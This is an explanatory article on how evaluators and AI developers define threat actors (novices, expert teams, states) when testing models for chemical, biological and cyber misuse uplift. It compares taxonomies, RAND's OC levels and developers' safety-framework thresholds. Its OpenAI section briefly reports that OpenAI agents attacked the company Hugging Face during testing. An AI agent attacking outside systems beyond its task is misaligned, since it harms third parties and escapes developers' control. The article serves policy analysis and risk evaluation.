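# Threat actor profiles in the assessment of dangerous AI capabilities

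## What a threat actor profile is and why capability tests need one

A threat actor profile is a written description of the person, group or state that an evaluator has in mind when testing whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. AI developers and some government institutes run such tests before a powerful model is released. The tests mostly cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their scores describe the model, but the risk also depends on who uses it, so the profile states what the actor already knows, how many people they work with, how much money and time they have, and which equipment and materials they can get.

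### One model, four users

The same answer from a model changes what different users can do by different amounts. Suppose a model correctly explains why a laboratory experiment failed. A novice without a laboratory may get very little from the answer, having nowhere to apply it and probably not having got far enough to need it. A trained expert might have found the fault alone after a few more attempts, so the answer saves time. A well-equipped organization can pass it to whoever runs the experiment and try again the same afternoon. A state programme quite likely employs someone who already knew it.

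*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a ladder and a gate to describe how an actor becomes able to cause harm. The gate is the point past which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, so a harm behind a high gate may be less severe than one behind a low gate. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, staff, legal authority and a way to distribute the product. Almost no actor starts at the bottom. A state or a criminal organization already has much of the ladder, and AI adds some of the missing rungs by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failures.

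The risk depends on what a user still lacks after getting the model's help. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but it does not supply centrifuges, and a user without them is about as far from a nuclear weapon as before. For a government that already has physicists and a civilian nuclear industry, the explanation might be one of the few things still missing.

This picture assumes that an AI's help is the same for everybody, which is probably wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask sharper questions and tell a good answer from a bad one. If so, the benefit may be small for people who cannot use the help, peak at intermediate skill, and fall again for specialists.

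On the actors themselves, Chan and colleagues expect lone individuals to gain mostly information and troubleshooting while physical execution goes on holding them back. Organized groups can pool skills and equipment, and so turn information into something they can act on. States, they argue, may gain less in relative terms, since they start from a high level, and yet more in absolute terms. (This is an argument about the actors; nobody has measured uplift inside a state weapons programme and published it.)

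A hypothetical example shows how relative and absolute gains can rank actors differently. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a state programme's chance from 60% to 66%. The novice's chance has grown tenfold and the state's by a tenth, but the novice has gained only 0.09 percentage points and the state 6. If a thousand novices try and only two states do, however, the expected number of completed weapons rises by 0.9 among the novices and by 0.12 among the states. Who got the most dangerous help therefore depends on the measure, and choosing the measure requires knowing how many actors of each kind there are.

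### The terms

A *threat actor* is a person, group or state that might deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm. An *actor profile* is a stated set of assumptions about that actor's skills, numbers, money, time, equipment and access. An *actor tier* is a class of threat actors with similar capability. The usual tiers are roughly the four users above: novice, skilled practitioner, organized group and state programme. Insiders, whose job or credentials give them legitimate access to restricted things, fit this ranking badly because a single insider may have access that a wealthy group lacks.

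Tiers are a shorthand that can hide large differences between actors. A lone microbiology graduate with almost no money and a small criminal gang with plenty of software skill might both be rated "moderately capable", yet they would want quite different help from a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, splits a profile into six attributes and grades each one separately.

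The related term *threat profile* is broader. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), it covers the actor, the malicious task, how the actor would use the model for that task, and how harm would result. One capability can therefore produce several threat profiles. The draft gives the example of automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organization and a nation state would use for different purposes.

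The *baseline* is what the actor could do without the AI system being tested, and *uplift* is the improvement over that baseline from having access to the system. Both are hard to pin down because *without the AI system* could mean with a library card, a search engine, or last year's chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sets the baseline at publicly available research and tools such as internet search, open literature and community forums. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam, the model being released, with Kimi K3, an existing model. The same model could give a novice a lot of uplift over a search engine and none over Kimi K3.

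*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI features, so a control group with "only" internet access may still get AI help.

People also disagree about what has to improve for a result to count as uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI brings an untrained person's practical skill up to competence at a complex technical task, as distinct from uplift in knowledge. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how organizations use the word and finds contradictions. RAND, a US research organization, counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI institute ties the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic's usage has a similar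 focus on CBRN but lacks a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the change from one model version to the next, with no human involved. Two developers could therefore both report "no significant uplift" after measuring very different things.

### The tests and what hangs on them

Evaluators mostly use three kinds of test. In an *automated benchmark*, a model answers set questions or carries out tasks, and a program scores the result. In *expert red-teaming*, specialists play the adversary and try to get dangerous help from the model. An *uplift trial* compares people who have access to the model with similar people who do not.

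Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, ranks capability tests by the resources they need and the strength of their evidence. Benchmarks are quick but often give only a partial view of what a model can do. Red-teaming and uplift trials take longer and need people, but provide better evidence about real-world risk. The tests also differ in how they represent the threat actor. A benchmark has no user, so whoever reads the score has to imagine one. Red-teamers do use the model, but they may know far more than the actor of concern. Only in an uplift trial do participants stand in for the actor directly, and the results apply to people like those participants, so a trial with undergraduates cannot settle much about virologists.

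Developers use these results to make decisions under their *safety frameworks*, which are published policies that set *capability thresholds* and the safeguards tied to them. A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Zhang describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which certain safeguards follow if a model crosses a threshold, and at the highest thresholds the developer may decline to release the model publicly.

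Capability thresholds often specify the threat actor. The Frontier Model Forum paraphrases a typical threshold as significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" in creating and deploying CBRN weapons. In a separate brief on biosafety, the Forum sees developers converging on this kind of "non-expert" threshold, although their wording varies a great deal. A developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold without deciding who counts as a non-expert. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* allows its non-subject-matter expert to have minimal technical education in a relevant science. Another evaluator might recruit people with no such education, get a lower score, and conclude that the same model is below the threshold.

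### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI can raise the risk of deliberate harm by giving more people an existing capability, or by giving the most capable people a new one. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced this distinction and linked each effect to a type of software. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would mainly widen access, because they gather scattered knowledge, explain it at a beginner's level and raise points the beginner had not thought to ask about. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data to design proteins and other agents, would mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they might produce agents more harmful than any found in nature.

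He set this out as a two-by-two grid. With neither technology, most individuals cannot obtain biological agents and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone bring existing capabilities to more people. Design tools alone extend what already highly capable actors can do. With both, more people can gain those extended capabilities, and this case seems to call for the most attention.

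Wider access mainly concerns the lower tiers (novices, partly trained individuals and small groups without a specialist), while the higher ceiling concerns expert-backed groups and states. Sandbrink added that states have hesitated over biological weapons partly because the effects were hard to predict and could reach their own troops. Tools that made the effects more predictable could therefore make the weapons more attractive to governments that already had the means.

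The earlier arithmetic can hold both effects. For each tier, let *n* be the number of actors who try, *p* the chance that one of them succeeds, and *h* the harm if they do. The risk that a model adds is then roughly the sum, over all tiers, of

*n*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀*h*₀

where 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Wider access mostly raises *p* in tiers where *n* is large. It may push up *n* as well, since, as Sandbrink noted, more people might try their hand at something that has come to look achievable. A higher ceiling raises *h*, in tiers where *n* is tiny and *p* was never the main obstacle. A test built to detect a change in a novice's *p* is blind to a change in a state's *h*.

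Sandbrink's 2023 split by actor still works, but his split by type of software looks much shakier. He himself called the risks largely speculative, and he expected the boundary between language models and design tools to blur, with language models perhaps eventually becoming the best design tools. The blurring now appears in developers' own documents. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic stated that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, could assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. That statement doesn't show that the model could provide such help, but it does mean that language models can no longer be classed only under "wider access".

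### No result without an actor

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They also depend on malicious actors' aims and resources, and on society's defences. For example, developers test whether a model can guide someone through practical laboratory work because experts regard laboratory skill as a bottleneck, an obstacle that keeps people from causing severe harm. Laboratory skill is a bottleneck for novices but not for practising microbiologists, so a developer whose model fails the test can be somewhat reassured about novices but has learned almost nothing about microbiologists.

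Zhang also argues that results without a stated actor cannot be compared with each other. When two laboratories assume different adversaries, each is "measuring a delta against a different zero". One objection is that organizations worry about different threats and should be free to. Zhang replies that a common format for profiles doesn't require them to agree about the threat and only makes their disagreement visible. That seems right, but the gain is modest, because results based on incompatible profiles still can't be combined, even when both profiles are clearly stated.

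The harder problem is that the actors are rare, hidden and mostly hypothetical. Cybersecurity has good catalogues of how attackers behave because there have been so many attacks to study. Those catalogues describe past attacks, as Zhang points out, but a developer about to release a model has to reason about people who have not yet acted. Evaluators cannot recruit would-be mass murderers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that realistic emulation may be too dangerous or unethical, and that even where it would be safe, a developer may be unable to reproduce an actor's time, resources or niche expertise. Evaluators use ordinary volunteers instead, and nobody knows how much this distorts the results because there are no results from real actors to compare them with.

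That leaves evaluators a lot of freedom in choosing the actor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the developer chose its pathogen and novice to give the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders, and acknowledges that the findings may not carry over to other threat models. But the actor who makes a study most convincing may not be the one most likely to do harm. The developer also concluded that neither model gives novices material help, although the trial was small and one participant was an outlier. Such a trial could easily miss a real effect, even for the type of actor it tested.

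NTI (2026), a non-profit organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, writes that biological evaluations can support claims about a model's capability, its safeguards or human uplift, but that "none of these evaluations directly measure biological risk". Getting from uplift to risk also requires estimates of how many people would try to cause harm and how much they could do, which no test of a model provides. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to base their threat actor profiles on real data, case studies and expert opinion, and to keep revising them. This is sensible advice, although there are very few cases to study.

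## The attributes that describe an actor and the scales that grade them

Zhang's six attributes form the rows of a grid. Each row has four or five tiers, from least to most capable, and a profile consists of one tier from each row. Many older schemes give an actor a single grade or put it in one of a few classes. Six grades carry more information than one, but the extra detail helps only if evaluators can assign the grades consistently and then decide which of the many possible actors to test for.

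### The six attributes

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Runs and controls their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Nothing relevant | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Does and troubleshoots the work alone | Has intuitive mastery, innovates |
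| Organizational capacity (C) | One person, or a cluster of up to 4 | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
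| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang built the grid using a method for making taxonomies that Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann published in 2013. The builder states the purpose of the classification, draws categories from theory or data, and revises them until the classification meets a list of stopping conditions. Zhang's purpose was to capture the capacities that would help an adversary cause harm with AI. He took the attributes from themes that recur in four works: a RAND report on the theft of AI models, another RAND report on measuring the biological capabilities of AI agents, a 2001 analysis of how to deter terrorism with CBRN weapons, and the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's seven-stage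 description of a cyberattack.

*Technical sophistication* means skill with AI, so an excellent hacker who has only typed questions into a chatbot belongs in the lowest tier. That tier doesn't distinguish careless users from practised ones who know how to get good answers out of a chatbot. The biggest steps are from using somebody else's service to running a model oneself, and from there to changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Both steps matter mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Zhang wrote the scheme chiefly for their developers. He adapted the tiers from a scale of hacking skill in STIX, a standard language for sharing information about cyber threats, and checked them against AI courses.

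*Prior domain knowledge* is what the actor knows about the harmful field without AI, so it is part of the baseline. The order of the tiers follows the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition, which has five stages from novice to expert. Zhang combined this model with Harry Collins's work on tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to pass on in writing. He also drew on *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sorts people into three classes. Her novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Her sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge and a relevant discipline but have never worked on developing a weapon. Her experts have both the theory and the practical experience.

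*Organizational capacity* describes how the people around an actor divide and direct the work. Successive tiers add an informal leader, defined roles, central command, and an institutional memory that outlasts the members. The bottom tier comes from research on lone attackers. The middle tiers follow Joshua Kilberg's 2012 typology of terrorist organizations, which he applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. Zhang added the top tier, which has no counterpart in either literature, to cover institutions capable of sustained research.

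*Operational infrastructure* covers the equipment, facilities and computing an actor already has. The two lowest tiers differ in access, because the general public cannot use university laboratories or obtain regulated materials. Actors in the next tier control their infrastructure, so they cannot lose it the way someone who uses an employer's laboratory can. Zhang borrowed this distinction from the Diamond Model, a 2013 framework for analysing computer intrusions, which separates infrastructure the attacker owns from infrastructure an intermediary owns. The top tier differs from the one below it in scale.

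*Financial capacity* is what the actor could buy beyond what they already have. Zhang set the tier boundaries by looking for clusters in what past attackers spent and then checking current prices. He calls the top tier preliminary because so few expensive operations are on record.

*Time horizon* is how long the actor pursues the harmful goal, including preparation. Zhang calibrated it with records of terrorist planning and of how long intruders stay inside a network before detection. This seems the weakest of the six definitions, because if AI makes an operation twice as fast, the same actor may drop a tier while becoming more dangerous. Zhang expects AI to shorten attacks, so added narrow tiers at the short end, but grading the time an actor has available would be safer, because a faster tool doesn't change it.

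### Writing a profile as a vector

A finished profile is a list, or vector, of six tiers. Zhang gives the example of a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology, coded (S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4). The code describes someone who can run their own AI model, has specific expertise, works alone, uses facilities that an institution controls, has less than $1,000, and has a time horizon of one to six months. An evaluator who is unsure of a tier can give a range, such as T1–T3 for a time horizon of a month or less.

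The notation makes omissions easy to see, such as a developer's profile with no entry for money. The evaluator can also hold five attributes fixed and vary the sixth, for instance by moving the researcher from F1 to F3 to ask whether a lack of money was limiting them.

Assigning the tiers is harder than reading them. Zhang rates this researcher S2 but describes minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which is S1 by his own definitions. His other example, a criminal group, rents its infrastructure but gets I3, the tier for infrastructure an actor owns and controls. These may be slips, but Zhang departed from his own definitions in both examples, and evaluators at different companies would probably disagree more often than that.

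### One scale for everything

RAND's operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, summarise the same kind of information in one number. They come from the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, about the theft of AI models. A company buying security needs to know which thieves its defences would stop, so RAND matched each level of attacker with a level of security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models.

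| Level | People | Budget for the operation | Time | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access to the target |
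| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of the public state of the art | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

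The levels apply to operations, and one organization can run operations at several levels. An experienced hacker's untargeted attack counts as OC1. The top cyber-capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, and OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. An evaluator who writes "OC5" to mean "a state" assumes that the state has made the operation one of its highest priorities. RAND warns that the level names are only intuitive examples and that the definitions take precedence.

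By definition, actors at each level can do everything that actors at lower levels can. This suits security, where a company wants defences that stop OC4 to stop OC3 as well, but it works less well as a description of actors. In Zhang's letters, OC1 is roughly C1, I1, F1 and T2, the outside hackers in OC3 are C2, I3, F3 and T4, and OC5 is C5, I4, F5 and T5. Staff, infrastructure, money and time all rise together, so the five levels leave out actors who rank high on one scale and low on another, such as a brilliant person with no money.

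Insiders fit poorly on RAND's scale. A senior researcher who decides to steal a model may have no budget and no attack infrastructure, yet RAND puts this person in OC3 beside a ten-person criminal operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain in a note to the definitions that robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The grouping therefore reflects the defender's costs, and someone testing whether a chatbot could help these actors would have no reason to put them together.

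A second problem with moving the OC levels from theft to misuse is that they measure the ability to steal something, which is different from the ability to do harm with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is of little direct use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although the thief could sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Similarly, someone able to hack into a company would not necessarily be able to make a weapon.

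Even for theft, an attacker's level predicts success better in some cases than in others. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND's feasibility scores also reflect the actor in each level who is best at the given attack, so a typical member of a mixed level like OC3 may be much weaker than its scores suggest. In the 2026 work, experts judged several ways of obtaining algorithmic insights feasible even for OC1, mainly because of defenders' human and process failures. Knowing the attacker's level adds little when such failures are the main reason an attack is feasible.

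### Skill without money, and money without skill

Cybersecurity analysts had already separated skill from resources in the STIX 2.0 standard. Its section *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* defines seven levels of skill: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. "None" is a complete novice, and "strategic" is an attacker who can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities. Resources have their own scale because a highly skilled attacker may have very few, while a minimally skilled one may have those of an organized crime ring.

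This is a good argument for at least two dimensions. But the levels describe attackers whom analysts are already tracking, and Zhang regards them as labels for exchanging intelligence that are not suited, as they stand, to setting up a test. Similar names can also mean different things. An earlier version, STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, describes innovators as largely responsible for discovering previously unknown software vulnerabilities and developing new attack techniques. Zhang's "pioneer" is someone who advances AI itself, so a world-class discoverer of vulnerabilities could be a STIX innovator but only S1 on his grid.

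In a 2024 biology report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson also used several dimensions. According to Zhang's summary, they separated individuals from groups and graded each by capability in AI research, training foundation models (large general-purpose models), customizing models, and biological research. Because three of those four capabilities concern AI, the breakdown is better suited to assessing who could build or adapt a dangerous model than who could carry out the physical work afterwards.

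Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, went back to whole classes of actor. His report for GovAI, a non-profit research organization, lists five:

- Non-expert individuals are one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree, a basic setup at home and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million.
- Highly skilled individuals are one to five people with relevant PhDs and perhaps access to a university facility, on the same budget.
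- A somewhat capable group has up to tens of relevant PhDs, a moderately sophisticated facility and $1 million to $100 million.
- A moderately capable group has more than tens of relevant PhDs, purpose-built facilities, plausibly a link to a state, and $10 million to $1 billion.
- A highly capable group is a world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities, probably a link to a state, and $100 million to $10 billion.

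These are easier to picture than a vector, and the classes of individual separate knowledge from money, since they share a budget but differ in training and facilities. In the higher classes, people, facilities and money increase together, much as they do in the OC levels. The budgets of neighbouring groups overlap, so a group with $50 million could be somewhat or moderately capable depending on its staff and facilities. That seems reasonable, because a group's capability rarely depends on money alone.

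Righetti used the classes mainly to limit his subject to epidemics caused by "lone wolves". He defines a lone wolf as an individual or a group of up to five who are not acting under the direction of a terrorist organization or a state. To estimate the risk, he grouped people more simply, by their degrees, which are a crude measure of skill but can be counted. The groups were people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else.

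The schemes don't match, and the same label can cover quite different people. Righetti would class a virologist with a PhD who has never worked on a weapon as a highly skilled individual, while Ouagrham-Gormley would class the same person as a sub-expert. A company that reports a test with "experts" may have recruited people whom Ouagrham-Gormley would put one class lower. At the lower end of the skill range, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "scientifically naive users" as people with no or very basic scientific knowledge or laboratory experience. A biology graduate is too well trained for that label but still fits Righetti's class of non-experts. The schemes also differ on group size, as five people acting together are lone wolves in Righetti's terms but a "group" on Zhang's grid.

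### Choosing from 12,500 actors

Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four allow 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 different profiles. No evaluator can test for more than a handful, so someone has to choose which profiles to test for.

Many of the combinations describe no real actor. For example, the scales allow an institution with hundreds of members, an institutional memory, under $1,000 and less than a day to act (C5, F1, T1, with anything in the other rows), but it is hard to imagine such an actor. Zhang writes that the tier assigned on one attribute doesn't constrain the others. That is true of the notation, but in most real actors the attributes are correlated, because money buys laboratories, laboratories attract trained staff, and organizations with staff tend to last. This correlation shortens the list of plausible actors, but it also makes it riskier to change one attribute and hold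 the rest fixed, since an actor who gained a million dollars would soon have different colleagues and equipment too.

The boundaries are also partly arbitrary. An actor with $49,000 and one with $51,000 fall in different tiers although nothing important separates them. Two of Zhang's headcount ranges include four, so four people could be a cluster or a group. The tier numbers are also only ranks. Going from P2 to P3 takes years of study, while going from F2 to F3 may take one large donation, so adding up the tiers would be meaningless. An authoritative scientist with no money (P5, F1) and a rich person with no relevant knowledge (P1, F5) would get the same total.

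Evaluators can choose actors better by starting from the help that a test measures. If a test measures whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work, the actor's prior knowledge and access to a laboratory matter much more than whether they have $20,000 or $200,000 left over. Actors who lack the same thing can usually share a test, which could reduce thousands of vectors to a few groups. However, deciding what each actor lacks takes the same expert judgement that the grid was supposed to make more systematic.

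A developer who chooses which actor to test for could also pick one whom the model happens not to help. Zhang proposes that companies publish their profiles before testing, as medical researchers register a trial before they see its results. An independent body would audit the profiles and keep a public registry of which parts of the grid the tests have covered. Publishing in advance would stop a developer from redefining the actor after an alarming result, but not from choosing a convenient one at the outset. The registry might prevent that, because outsiders could see which actors nobody had tested for.

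Zhang restricted the grid to capacities, so it has no row for motive or for how many such actors exist, though a risk assessment needs both. The grid also gives a group one grade for knowledge, even if a single member knows all the biology and the rest know none. An evaluator would have to record this information beside the vector, particularly how knowledge is distributed within the group, since the arrest or departure of that one member could take the group from P4 to P1.

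No evaluator is known to have validated the scheme. Zhang checked it himself against the stopping conditions of the method he had used to build it. He concluded that the tiers are distinct and that the attributes cover the actors named in developers' published policies. He didn't have independent people grade the same actors, though this would be easy to arrange. A dozen evaluators could each work alone to assign the six tiers for the same ten written case histories, and researchers could then count how often they agreed.

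## The actors named in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers choose one or two of the thousands of possible profiles and write them into the capability thresholds of their safety frameworks. The descriptions are short, often a single phrase, but they determine whose abilities evaluators have to estimate and how soon the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, both name actors. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon also name actors in their 2025 frameworks, which the table paraphrases.

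| Developer | Actor at the lower or only threshold | Actor at the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An expert, or nobody in particular if the model can do all the work through connected equipment |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
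| Google DeepMind (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | None |
| Meta (2025) | Actors of low and moderate skill | Highly skilled actors |
| Amazon (2025) | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | None |

The developers classify threat actors by different criteria. OpenAI and Amazon use knowledge, Google DeepMind uses resources, and Meta uses skill. Anthropic uses education for its lower threshold and mainly money and staff for its upper one. A virologist with little money would therefore fit Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's definition of a novice.

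### OpenAI's novice and expert

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. *Counterfactual* means that the help counts only if the novice could not have managed without it. OpenAI's baseline for this comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A new model can therefore cross the threshold even if it helps no more than last year's model did. This seems right for a company that releases several models a year, because if each model were compared only with the previous one, every increase could look small while the total grew large. The drawback is that a study run now cannot test a control group under the actual conditions of 2021.

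OpenAI's "novice" has some background, unlike a novice in the ordinary sense. The background must be "relevant", but OpenAI doesn't specify to what. A biology degree, a chemistry degree or a year as a laboratory technician might all qualify. The definition probably corresponds to P2 on Zhang's grid, perhaps P3. It leaves the other five attributes blank, so this novice might have a budget of $500 or $5 million, and a weekend or two years to work.

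OpenAI associates this threshold with more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state actors using known agents. The concern is therefore wider access, and the actor OpenAI describes fits that concern fairly well.

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat comparable to those in the most dangerous class of biological agents recognized by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention, when connected to tools and equipment. The second route needs no skilled person. The actor is whoever owns the equipment and gives the instruction, so a profile of that actor would mostly describe their infrastructure and money.

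OpenAI does not define "expert". The word could mean someone with a new doctorate or a veteran of a weapons programme, and Ouagrham-Gormley would count the first as only a sub-expert. The difference matters because OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High, but also requires them during development at Critical. Its stated policy at Critical is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

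In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices meet new laws. It has three CBRN tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly. The bottom tier covers models that offer little beyond a search engine, and also those that give experts minor uplift or lower the barriers they face. No other tier covers help for experts with known weapons. OpenAI seems to reason that an expert could already make a known weapon, so the model changes little. But an expert's chance of success may be well short of certain, and a model could then raise it substantially.

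The definitions may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and an upcoming model looked as if it might reach Critical in cybersecurity. In its own, milder announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework so that it brings together safeguards on monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The announcement doesn't mention the biological novice or expert.

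### Anthropic's science graduate

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It differs from OpenAI's High threshold in almost every clause, although the two sound much alike and people often treat them as equivalent.

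Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate STEM degree, which would include a civil engineer or a computer scientist. OpenAI specifies a "relevant" background, which would probably exclude both. OpenAI's actor only has to create the threat, while Anthropic's also has to deploy it. However, Anthropic requires only that the help be significant, while OpenAI requires that it enable the novice to succeed. Anthropic also explicitly mentions groups, and four graduates from different departments may together know much more than any one of them.

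A model could therefore cross one threshold and not the other. Suppose one model could bring a biology graduate to the point of making an agent but was useless on everything after that. It would reach OpenAI's High and might not reach Anthropic's lower threshold. Another might be of great help to a mechanical engineer at every stage without ever getting the engineer to a working weapon, and the results would be reversed. (Anthropic now treats its models as having reached the lower threshold, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.)

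Anthropic also uses actors to set the strength of safeguards. For the lower threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and "relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. For the upper threshold, it wants safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed actors would be unlikely to defeat reliably, with security roughly at the level RAND matched to its OC4 attackers. The person who steals a model needn't be the person who builds the weapon, so these are two separate profiles. Anthropic makes a similar point when it adds that the security needed depends on the strongest plausible actors outside any credible system of AI regulation.

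### From state programmes to well-resourced teams

Anthropic has changed the actor named in its upper threshold at least twice in fourteen months. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the CBRN development of "moderately resourced state programs". Its stated purpose was to clarify which capabilities would need safeguards stronger than ASL-3, the set of protections it was then preparing (Anthropic, 2026).

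Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. By April, in version 3.1, its example of the actor was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic probably replaced the state with a team in the February rewrite, since the list of changes for version 3.1 doesn't mention this threshold. The changelog describes the February version only as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no reason for the replacement.

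The substitution widened the range of actors, because a criminal organization or a well-funded sect can be an expert-backed team but not a state programme. The range of weapons also narrowed, from all four CBRN types to chemical and biological ones. That makes some sense for the new actor, since nuclear weapons are largely confined to states. OpenAI similarly prioritizes biological evaluations and notes that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development because so much of the knowledge is classified.

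In May 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold again, and version 3.4 keeps the new wording.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Since version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced expert-backed teams | A well-resourced team |
| Model's contribution | Significant help | Stands in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Work covered | Creating or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment |
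| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic describes the new actor further in footnotes. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading international universities, and the "small number" of specialists might be hundreds. Anthropic says it chose a kind of team that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

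The most important change between April and May 2026 is that the team described is no longer backed by experts whom the model would help. The May team has money and capable young scientists but lacks the rare specialist, and the question is whether the model can replace that person.

Anthropic's changelog calls the change a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's safety tests, calls the change a clarification of what the earlier threshold was meant to cover. The system card adds that past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that it had not crossed the new one.

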